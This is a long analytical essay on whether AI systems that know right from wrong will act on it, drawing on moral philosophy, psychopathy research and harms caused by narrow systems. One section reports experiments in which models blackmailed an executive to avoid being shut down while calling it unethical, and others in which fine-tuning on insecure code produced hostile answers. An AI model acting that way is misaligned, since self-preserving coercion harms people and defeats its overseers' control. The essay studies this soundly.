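Moral internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgement motivates by itself. On this view, if the mother sincerely judges that opening her daughter's letters is wrong, she already has some motive to leave them shut. Moral externalists think that she has this motive only if she also cares about doing right, or about her daughter, and that she could make the judgement without caring about either.

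Socrates held a strong form of internalism, according to which nobody knowingly does wrong. Anyone who has felt guilty while telling a lie has some reason to doubt this. A weaker form holds that a moral judgement brings some motive to act on it, but that a stronger motive can override it. This is more plausible but less useful to the family, because an assistant might have a slight motive to respect the daughter's privacy and a much stronger one to finish sorting the post, in which case it would open the letters.

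Externalists often appeal to the amoralist, an imagined person who makes the same moral judgments as everyone else but is not at all motivated by them. An example is a landlord who agrees that it is wrong to keep a tenant's deposit on a false pretext, explains very well why it is wrong, and keeps the deposit without any reluctance or guilt. Externalists find him easy to imagine. Internalists can reply that by "wrong" he means only "what other people call wrong".

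Philosophers have not settled this, but the companion claim fails either way. If the externalists are right, the assistant may judge correctly without caring. If the internalists are right, an assistant that doesn't care is not judging sincerely, but it could still give the same excellent answers as the landlord and pass the dialogue test. We would then need to know whether the assistant is sincere, which we can't learn by testing it on more cases about ladders.

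Internalism may not apply to much of what the assistant learns, because it is a view about people's own moral judgements, and "people in this street object to having their letters read" is a belief about the neighbours. An anthropologist can hold many beliefs of that kind about a community without feeling motivated to follow its rules.

### Whether psychopathic offenders know right from wrong

Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. People with these traits might be real amoralists, who know what is wrong and do it anyway. They might also behave badly because they don't know what is wrong, in which case they would be no evidence that a person can know what is right without doing it.

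The best-known evidence of ignorance comes from a test that Turiel and Smetana used with children, who had to say whether an act would still be wrong if somebody in authority allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* describes a small study by the psychologist James Blair in which psychopaths failed to separate moral wrongs from broken conventions. Oddly, though, they tended to say that no transgression would become acceptable, whoever permitted it. This may not show ignorance, because a prisoner who hopes to look reformed has an obvious reason to condemn everything.

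*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012) describes a version of the test that made this tactic harder. The researchers gave 109 imprisoned offenders a forced choice between the two kinds of wrong, and total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. This larger study is better evidence than Blair's and suggests most of these offenders could tell a moral wrong from a breach of convention.

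Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some of the studies used sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a train that would otherwise kill five people. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to these dilemmas (about 2.6 per cent of shared variance) and at 0.10 with unusual moral reasoning on Kohlberg-style tests (about 1 per cent). Even the larger figure may overstate any ignorance of what is right, because Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the unusual answer, and some philosophers think it is the right one.

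Individual studies conflict. In one, psychopathic people gave more weight to self-interest and less to human rights. Two others found no significant connection between psychopathy and moral development, and a 1977 study found that psychopathic people reasoned at a higher level than others. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser reported in 2010 that psychopathic offenders judged sacrificial dilemmas much as healthy people did, and concluded that such offenders understand moral principles but don't care about them.

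Two later studies tested this idea by separating judgement from choice. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* asked 102 students both "Is it acceptable to ...?" and "Would you ...?" about the same dilemmas. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call it acceptable. *Rational, emotional, or both?* predicted the same pattern in criminal offenders and also found no significant link between psychopathy and judgement. But offenders' overall psychopathy scores were not meaningfully related to their moral decisions either; only the separate components of psychopathy were. Saying what one would do in a hypothetical dilemma is also very different from doing it.

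Some evidence supports the other side. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that people can answer the standard dilemmas from abstract principles, without any sense of how the victim feels. When the researchers asked separately about distress and physical harm, psychopathic traits did affect people's judgements. *Beyond Trolleyology* discusses a study in which researchers asked some American online workers what they personally found acceptable and others what society would find acceptable. If psychopathy only weakened people's commitment to the rules, it should have affected only the first group's answers. The results suggested that both commitment and understanding play a part.

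So people with strong psychopathic traits seem to know most of what other people know about right and wrong, perhaps with gaps where the judgement depends on sensing distress. Sotala's acquaintance, who long thought that crying was a tactic, had such a gap. These people are not perfect examples of the philosophers' amoralist, but their moral knowledge is far closer to normal than their conduct is, which makes the companion claim doubtful even for human beings. The Iowa patients whose brains were damaged in adulthood are further evidence against it, since they behaved badly despite keeping their moral knowledge.

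### Whether a general intelligence would revise its goals

A machine might instead become safe by thinking about its goals and improving them. Müller and Cannon rely on this possibility when they object to the standard argument for catastrophe. They think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, and they find that it still fails when either sense is used throughout.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, an intelligent system can presumably reflect on its goals, as people do, so it is no longer obvious that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If it means instrumental intelligence in both, it is unclear how the system would escape human control. A program that only finds good moves in a board game, for example, considers nothing beyond the board. To be dangerous, it would have to reason more broadly and recognize that it can't win if somebody switches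 it off.

Müller and Cannon ask why the wider view would stop there. They imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo that can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but apparently can't think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary. They reject four possible defences of it because people sometimes do revise their goals. The defences are that such a machine couldn't reflect on its goals, that it wouldn't bother to, that it would reflect but never revise them, or that it would revise them but not act on the new ones.

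Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, though he leaves open how often it would. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, since that is what having a goal means. But he thinks it would rarely revise its goals. To decide whether a new goal is better than the old one, a machine needs a standard of "better", and its only standard is the old goal.

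Suppose the household assistant's one final goal is to summarise as much post as possible, and the mother persuades it to consider adopting respect for privacy instead. It estimates that it will summarise 3,000 letters next year if it keeps its goal and 400 if it changes. Although it fully understands the proposal, it keeps its goal because 3,000 is better by its present standard.

There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger machine threatens to destroy a paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it comes across, but offers to build and maintain a mountain of paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximiser accepts because this produces the most paperclips, so it changes its values without any moral insight.

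The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't look beyond paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

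Like Hendrycks, he therefore names three claims that would have to be true for intelligence to produce good conduct: moral realism (there are objective moral truths), a strong form of moral cognitivism (any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them) and moral internalism (any such agent that learns them is compelled to act on them).

All three are controversial among philosophers, and the hopeful conclusion requires all of them. Someone who gave each a 70 per cent chance and treated them as independent would be only about 34 per cent confident that all three are true (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The conclusion also requires a strong form of internalism, in which other motives cannot defeat the moral one.

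Even a machine that obeyed the true morality might be bad for people. If the true morality required maximizing pleasure, a perfectly moral machine might convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom discusses this possibility and suggests a compromise that would set the Milky Way aside for humans. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it.

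Müller and Cannon consider a machine that has moral insight but no moral motivation. They ask whether such a machine is possible, whether a superintelligence could lack all motivation, and whether it would be dangerous if it did. The last two questions miss the worrying case, which is a machine like the letter-summarising assistant that has plenty of motivation but no moral motivation.

Their comparison with people is still useful. People revise their goals partly because they have so many, and a father who cares about both his career and his children can question one goal in light of the other. A machine with a single goal has no other goal to judge it by, but a language model trained on human writing might well be more like the father. Häggström reports a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong that there may be a limited number of goals on which reflective machines would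 settle. If so, the starting point would matter a great deal, and developers would have to choose it well.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) more firmly rejects the separation of intelligence from values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to expect an evolved intelligence to have values of some kind, but those values need not be moral. AlphaGo also learned in training to tell good positions from bad, where "good" meant likely to win.

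The essay *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* contends that Bostrom's arguments support only the theoretical possibility that a clever machine would lack moral motives, and that people then use the orthogonality thesis as if it made hostile AI likely. That complaint is fair. But the possibility alone is enough to refute the claim that a machine able to learn moral judgements is guaranteed to act on them.

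### The genie and the dispute over GPT-4

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who later worked there, published the essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". It opens with reasoning very close to the diary argument and its companion. According to this reasoning, a machine that doesn't understand the instruction "Be friendly" is too stupid to harm anyone, and one that does understand it should be very easy to make obey.

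Bensinger says that this overlooks the possibility of a machine that understands exactly what its makers meant but doesn't aim for it. He explains that programmers have to give the machine its goals while it is still too weak to grasp what they mean. By the time it can understand them, it already has whatever goals they managed to write down, and it has no reason to replace those with the ones they wished they had written. Telling it to become friendly once it is clever enough doesn't help, because the programmers would have to spell out that instruction for the weak version too.

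He also expects intelligence to be easier to improve than friendliness, because intelligence helps with almost any goal, while friendliness helps with hardly any goal besides being friendly. A machine also quickly finds out when its predictions are wrong, but a half-good machine that edits its own values might make them worse as easily as better.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that understanding alone produces obedience. But it depends on an order of events that doesn't fit language models. They learn most of their moral knowledge in pretraining, before developers shape their conduct, so the later training can use that knowledge.

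In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 should have changed minds at MIRI. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to most ethical questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett's argument was about specifying values, which means producing something that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. He thought that MIRI had expected this to be hard and that GPT-4 came close to doing it about as well as an average person could. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had thought a superintelligence would fail to understand them.

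Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread him. He said that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people would approve of. On his account, the complexity of human values mattered because it made it harder to put the right values into a machine's own preferences. The two sides therefore describe the old predictions differently:

| | Barnett's account of what MIRI predicted | Yudkowsky's and his allies' account |
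|---|---|---|
| Understanding values | A superintelligence would manage it | A superintelligence would manage it |
| Specifying values | Hard in itself, because values are complex | Complexity makes the right values harder to instil, and a source of good answers doesn't solve that |
| Caring about values | Hard as well | Hard, and the heart of the problem |

The written record partly supports each side. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, warned in a 2016 paper that it would be hard to extract people's preferences safely from a model of a human. He also used the film *Fantasia* as a fairly realistic picture of misbehaving AI, because the enchanted broom floods the room after Mickey Mouse leaves most of what he wants out of his instructions. Both are worries about specification, but MIRI also stated in its 2017 research agenda that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals would still have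 to be built to pursue them. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues has conceded that they didn't expect AI to get so good at language so early, before it could match people at science.

Barnett seems to be right that his opponents once treated specification as a serious difficulty in its own right, and that it now looks easier, but people disagree about how much this helps. One critic compared consulting GPT-4 to telephoning a stranger and asking what is good, which is also easy to arrange and doesn't make a powerful machine safe. Others answered that a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the situation, whereas a language model can be part of the machine that makes the decision. Anthropic already uses a model's judgements about written principles as training feedback, so a machine's moral knowledge can help shape its conduct. But somebody has to connect the knowledge to the conduct, and neither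 side thinks GPT-4's good answers show that it would act on them.

### Models that call an act wrong and do it

Experiments can now directly test whether AI systems act on what they know is right. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues had language models handle email at a fictional company. Each model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Several models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but sent the threat anyway.

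These models made the correct moral judgement. An internalist might object that they only wrote the word "unethical" without sincerely judging anything, as with the landlord, but the blackmail would harm the executive just the same. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers built the scenario to leave few other options. Some models may also have taken it for a test or a story. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being evaluated. This makes play-acting a less likely explanation, though a model's written remarks are an imperfect guide to what influenced it.

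Conduct can also change while moral knowledge presumably stays much the same. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and didn't mention them to the user. The examples contained no opinions about ethics. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none. The same code did not have this effect when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

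The comparison with the security class suggests that the model had learned something about the kind of assistant that deceives people, not just a habit of writing bad code. If so, its moral knowledge may have helped the misconduct spread. Training a system on secretly unsafe code can produce contempt for humans only if the system already represents the two as similar.

Model size did not clearly protect against emergent misalignment. In Betley's experiments, the smaller GPT-4o-mini showed almost none of the effect. But in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters by training them on other harmful material, such as bad medical advice. Some of their larger models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. The choice of training examples seems to matter at least as much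 as model size.

The same sensitivity to training can also be used to improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the damage in a model with emergent misalignment. In the Anthropic experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training on ethical reasoning sharply reduced bad conduct. This is fairly good evidence that teaching a model moral reasons can improve what it does as well as what it says.

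The improvement doesn't support the companion claim, because it came from training aimed at conduct. The models in the blackmail experiment could already have explained to the mother why letters are private. To find out whether her assistant is safe with letters, she has to watch how it handles them, preferably when it has some reason to open them and doesn't expect her to look.

### What people infer from intelligence

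Many people seem to find the companion claim natural. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies, with 3,895 participants in all, on whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. In most of the studies, participants read about an invented system called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that the agent had very high or very low intelligence. Others read that the agent's intelligence had jumped because of a breakthrough in machine learning, for OmegaAI, or a pill, for Tom.

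Participants consistently rated the more intelligent agents as more moral. A pilot study illustrated the machine's intelligence with vaccine research, which sounds benevolent and could have explained the effect. The researchers removed such examples from the later studies, and the effect remained.

It might also be reasonable to expect a cleverer machine to *know* more about morality. Myers and Everett therefore asked participants separately about moral competence (including understanding norms and explaining judgements) and moral motivation (including wanting to help others and avoid harm). They also told participants to think of intelligence purely as instrumental intelligence.

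Participants still inferred better motives from greater intelligence. In the study that raised the agents' intelligence on these terms, ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale for Tom and 2.5 for OmegaAI. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI, so participants expected greater intelligence to improve the machine's motives about twice as much as the man's. In the final study, the researchers asked participants directly what the change in intelligence would do, and they again expected it to improve the agents' motives.

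Myers and Everett allow that the inference may be roughly right about many current systems, because developers work hard on how their most capable models behave. But the behavior would then be due to that work, and anyone who attributes it to intelligence will misjudge a capable model that never had such training or has had it removed. Their participants were all from the United Kingdom and judged invented agents from short descriptions, so they might not treat a real assistant the same way.

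People also inferred intelligence from morality. Participants who read that an agent was very low in morality rated it as less intelligent than those who read that it was highly moral. This inference is close to step 3 of the diary argument, which concludes from the assistant's moral failure that it lacks general intelligence. The effect was stronger for Tom than for OmegaAI, so people may be applying to machines a habit they learned from judging one another.

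The results for trust and danger were less consistent. When OmegaAI became more intelligent, participants trusted it about two points more on the seven-point scale, while their trust in Tom hardly changed. They also rated OmegaAI as slightly less dangerous in that study, though the evidence for this was weak. In another study, its intelligence made no difference to how dangerous it seemed. In the final study, participants expected the same increase in intelligence to make the machine both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

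## How systems without general intelligence cause harm

Step 4 of the diary argument is the claim that whatever lacks general intelligence is not dangerous. Courts, public inquiries and researchers have collected a good deal of evidence against this claim, if "dangerous" means able to cause serious harm. Some of the systems involved are so simple that a person could do their calculations with a pocket calculator.

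A rough measure of the harm a system does is the product of three numbers:

expected harm = number of uses × chance that each use goes wrong × harm when it does

In an invented example, a clerk decides 2,000 benefit claims a year and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. The government then introduces a crude rule to decide 400,000 claims a year, and 20 per cent of those decisions are wrong. Each wrong decision costs somebody $500.

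| | Claims | Error rate | Wrong decisions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | $50,000 |
| 200 clerks | 400,000 | 5% | 20,000 | $10 million |
| The crude rule | 400,000 | 20% | 80,000 | $40 million |

The rule makes 800 times as many mistakes as the clerk because it is four times as likely to be wrong about any one claim and decides 200 times as many claims. It makes 80,000 mistakes, but the 200 clerks who would otherwise do the work would make 20,000, so using the rule adds 60,000.

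General intelligence may reduce the chance of a mistake, but it is not itself one of the three numbers. The number of uses depends mostly on how much a system costs and how many people decide to use it, and a rule that can be applied without thought costs very little.

The measure counts a $500 loss the same for a family with savings as for one without. Because it is an average, it doesn't distinguish steady small losses from a tiny chance of a catastrophe. It also leaves out that the rule makes the same mistake about everyone in the same position, while clerks will make different mistakes, some of which a colleague may notice.

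### Robodebt

Australia's government ran a scheme much like the invented one. From July 2015 to November 2019, it used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to look for social security overpayments. The Federal Court of Australia (2021) described the method when it approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The system spread a person's income from tax records evenly over the fortnights under review and compared these averages with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the averages implied an overpayment and the person supplied no further information, the government demanded the money back.

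Averaging works for people with a steady wage, but it can produce false debts for people whose income varies. A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, when she claims no benefit, and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefit and truthfully reports no income. Her A$13,000, spread over 26 fortnights, comes to A$500 a fortnight. If the rules allow claimants to earn A$150 a fortnight and reduce their benefit by 50 cents for every dollar above that, the system calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × (500 − 150) = A$175 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefit. It bills her for A$2,275, although she owes nothing.

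The court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. The government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The claims were unlawful because averages alone did not prove a debt, so some of these people may still have owed something.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later examined how this had happened. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, officials compared averaged debts with hand-calculated ones in 2014, before the scheme began, and found that just over 95 per cent of the averaged debts were different. Officials had used averaging before Robodebt too, but rarely, and usually with the claimant's agreement and other evidence that the average was realistic. The arithmetic was much the same under Robodebt, but the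 government applied it to far more people and dropped most of the checks.

The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme. Other people described years of distress at what felt to them like an accusation of cheating. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion, but the commission estimated that the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million, a net cost of A$565 million. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and SBS News put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

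Moral competence in the system might have prevented this. A considerate clerk would have noticed that a student with casual work probably had an uneven income, and would have hesitated to accuse her without evidence. The commission remarked that "Empathy could not be programmed into the Scheme," and thought the lack of a human element was a key factor in the harm.

But many people with ordinary moral competence worked on Robodebt or complained about it, and it still ran for more than four years. A government lawyer warned in 2014 that the method might not be consistent with the law. Officials then removed the word "averaging" from the proposal that went to Cabinet, and the commission concluded that one of them had intended to mislead ministers. In March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful, but the department neither appealed nor stopped using it. A morally competent program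 could have refused to send the letters only if its owners had let it, and these owners were ignoring their own lawyers.

Most of the fault lay with the institution. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, compares the scheme to giving a job to an underqualified employee, and blames the people who misjudged what the machine could do. The commission recommended a clear way to challenge automated decisions, publication of the rules behind them and a body to audit them. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that later reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

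Robodebt was not technically an AI system, as a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out. It still falls under step 4, which covers any system without general intelligence. Restricting step 4 to AI would exclude Robodebt, but replacing simple averaging with something more sophisticated does not make a program safer.

Simple programs make many other important decisions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, including whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they report that most of these uses rely on decades-old statistical methods.

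### Engagement ranking in Myanmar

Robodebt was bad at its task. A system can also cause harm by doing its task well, if its designers have chosen the wrong task. The feeds on social media are a familiar example. When somebody opens the app, a ranking program estimates how likely that person is to respond to each available post, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. In a simplified form,

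score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reaction × chance of a reaction)

The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had, from 2017, given reactions such as the angry face five times the weight of a like when ranking posts. In an invented example, a notice about a vaccination clinic has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reaction, so its score is (1 × 0.10) + (5 × 0.01) = 0.15. A false rumour about a neighbouring community might have a 4 per cent chance of a like and an 8 per cent chance of an angry face, which gives it a score of 0.44 and puts it above the notice. The program has predicted people's responses accurately, but the score does not depend on whether the rumour is true or what readers might do about it.

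For many people in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet. In August 2017 the country's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate. The mission described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, and the company's response as slow and ineffective. Later that year Facebook acknowledged that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence.

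The mission did not measure how much of the violence Facebook had caused, and called for an independent investigation of that question. Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), concluding that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya. Its evidence includes internal company documents. According to one, more than 70 per cent of the views of a video of Wirathu, a monk known for preaching against Muslims, had come from automatic suggestions after other videos. This is good evidence that recommendations spread such material, though the document dates from 2020, well after the worst violence.

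It is much harder to say what would have happened with a different ranking program. Myanmar's soldiers ran fake pages to stir up hatred, and people shared hateful posts without any help from an algorithm. Narayanan and Kapoor note that research on the harms of social media is generally inconclusive and contested, because harms are so hard to attribute to a particular product. There is strong evidence that Facebook helped people spread incitement in Myanmar, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many deaths the ranking contributed to.

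A morally competent ranking program could plausibly have reduced the harm by recognising a call for murder and moving it down the feed, even if many people were likely to respond. But it would have needed to read Burmese. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook's translation tool had translated a Burmese post calling for the killing of Muslims as a remark about not having a rainbow. The company also had only two Burmese speakers reviewing reported posts in early 2015.

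The designers would also have had to let the program's moral judgement outweigh engagement. Even a program that recognised incitement perfectly would have kept promoting it if its score depended only on clicks and comments. Local activists had warned Facebook for years, so the software's limited understanding was probably not the only reason the problem continued.

### The drug-discovery program

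In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Urbina worked for a small American company that used machine learning to suggest new medicines. Its program proposed molecules and scored them by their likely usefulness and safety, so it normally avoided any that looked poisonous. When a Swiss government laboratory asked the company to speak about how such technology could be misused, the researchers prepared by changing the scoring to favor toxicity.

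In less than six hours, the program proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the threshold the researchers had set. These included some known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar molecules that it predicted would be at least as toxic. The researchers wrote that they had worked in the field for decades without seriously considering this kind of misuse.

The result shows that somebody can turn a narrow program to a very different purpose without making it more intelligent, but not that the program could have produced a weapon. The researchers didn't make or test any of the molecules, and a predicted toxicity can easily be wrong. The known weapons on the list were already public knowledge. Anyone who wanted to use the list would also have to make a substance, survive making it and find a way to deliver it, while suppliers and governments watch for people trying to buy the ingredients.

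The expected-harm formula needs careful reading here because its result can be an unlikely outcome. Suppose, again with invented figures, that criminals make 100 attempts to misuse such a program, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success, and that a success would injure 2,000 people. The expected harm is 100 × 0.001 × 2,000 = 200 injuries, but there is about a 90 per cent chance that nobody gets hurt and about a 10 per cent chance that at least 2,000 people do.

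Moral competence would be of limited use here, because the program has information about molecules but not about people. A toxicologist who wants to recognise poisons or develop an antidote might ask it for much the same list as a poisoner. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about language models. A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish an honest advertising campaign from a fraud. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for example in checks on people who try to buy dangerous materials.

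Even a program that could distinguish a poisoner from a toxicologist would not stop someone who had a copy and knew how to edit its scoring, as Urbina and his colleagues did with theirs. If somebody had used the list to hurt people, that person would have deserved most of the blame.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It soon reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he said it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

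David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov, gives the reasons for Petrov's decision in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Petrov knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it. Soviet ground radar had not detected anything. He also thought that a real American attack would use far more than five missiles, because a small attack would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate.

A calculation with invented figures shows why such doubts are reasonable, even about a good detector. Suppose that an attack has a one in 100,000 chance of happening on a given night. The detector raises the alarm on 99 per cent of nights with an attack and on one in 1,000 nights without one. The probability that an alarm is real is

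(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01

So about 99 in 100 alarms would be false, because attacks are much rarer than the detector's mistakes. Petrov did not have figures like these. He told the BBC in 2013 that the computer had given the alert its highest reliability rating, and that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

Petrov may have done less to prevent a nuclear war than people often claim. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for other evidence. Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have decided to use nuclear weapons on the basis of a single system. This is plausible, though governments have an interest in making such reassuring claims. Most of what is publicly known about the night also comes from Petrov himself. Still, the false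 alarm did happen, at a time when the Soviet leadership was unusually afraid of an American attack, and it would have been risky to have an officer on duty who simply passed on what the computer reported.

Moral competence in the satellites would have made no difference, because a system that cared about human life but mistook sunlight for missiles would still have reported missiles. Petrov relied on broad knowledge that the system lacked. In a few minutes, he combined what he knew about new equipment, radar and how people plan wars. The system's lack of general intelligence was part of the danger, because it could not check whether its own report made sense.

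Robodebt had nobody in Petrov's position to question the system's output. The royal commission found no meaningful human intervention in calculating and notifying debts during the scheme's main online phase, according to a passage quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

Human oversight does not always prevent harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program made by the company Epic to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One reason was that it had learned to use antibiotic prescriptions as a predictor, and these predict sepsis very well but only after somebody has spotted it. Doctors who trust the program may miss patients it fails to flag, or they may ignore a correct alert after seeing too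 many false ones.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

More recent figures suggest that reported harm from AI is growing. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, uses counts from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm. The 2025 edition reports 233 incidents for 2024, up 56 per cent from 2023, and the 2026 edition reports 362 for 2025.

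These counts are a poor measure of total harm. The database relies largely on news reports, so the number rises when journalists cover AI more as well as when AI does more damage. A single entry may concern one embarrassing chatbot or an incident affecting hundreds of thousands of people. Many recent entries also involve language models, which may or may not count as weak systems, so the rise is not direct evidence about step 4.

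Self-driving cars are a clearer example, since a program that can only drive does not have general intelligence. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 of its driverless taxis because the taxis could drive past a school bus that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such cases since the start of the school year, none of which caused injuries. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and federal regulators opened an investigation. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the collision.

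The taxis needed to recognise when they had to wait for a school bus, and stop. Understanding the value of children's lives would not have helped them do this, though it is the reason for the rule and a ten-year-old could explain it. All the taxis ran similar software, so they shared the fault, and one update could correct it in the whole fleet.

Here too, weak systems should be compared with the people they replace. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had far fewer crashes involving injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Waymo was studying its own product, but if the result is roughly right, replacing human drivers with a narrow program reduces expected harm. Plenty of other weak systems also reduce expected harm, and the evidence against step 4 doesn't imply that weak systems are usually worse than the people they replace. But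 step 4 is a claim about all weak systems, so it is false if even a few are dangerous.

### What a defender of step 4 can reply

A defender might say that these are all examples of people harming people. Officials sent the debt notices, soldiers and mobs killed the Rohingya, and a poisoner would have had to make the poison. Narayanan and Kapoor are somewhat sympathetic to this view. They expect most serious risks to come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, with the technology amplifying problems society already has.

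This is often right about blame, but people also call things dangerous when they cannot be blamed for anything, such as a car with faulty brakes. A mother deciding whether to let the assistant sort the post wants to know what is likely to happen if she does, rather than whether she or the developer would be at fault for any harm.

The defender might add that organisations test systems before relying on them, but testing helps only if people act on the results. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a machine without common sense would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Their argument is a good reason to doubt stories in which an absurdly literal machine ends up in charge of the world. However, Robodebt had in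 effect failed its test in 2014, when 95 per cent of the averaged debts came out different, and the government introduced it anyway.

A better reply is that "dangerous" was only meant to describe systems able to take control from people. On this reading, the four cases are not counterexamples. In November 2019 a minister told the department to stop raising debts from averages, and it stopped. Officials had protected the scheme from its critics for years, but the program did nothing to protect itself. Facebook's engineers could change the ranking whenever the company wanted. The drug-discovery program could not have detected that somebody was about to close it, and the Soviet satellites had neither goals nor any means of pursuing them.

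Systems without general intelligence do not take control because they lack the abilities it would require. As Loosemore pointed out, a machine that took control would have to outwit the people trying to stop it. It would probably also need to know about computers and money, and be able to learn about whatever its opponents tried next. These abilities roughly amount to general intelligence, or at least a large part of it. Step 4 is therefore far more plausible if it covers only taking control.

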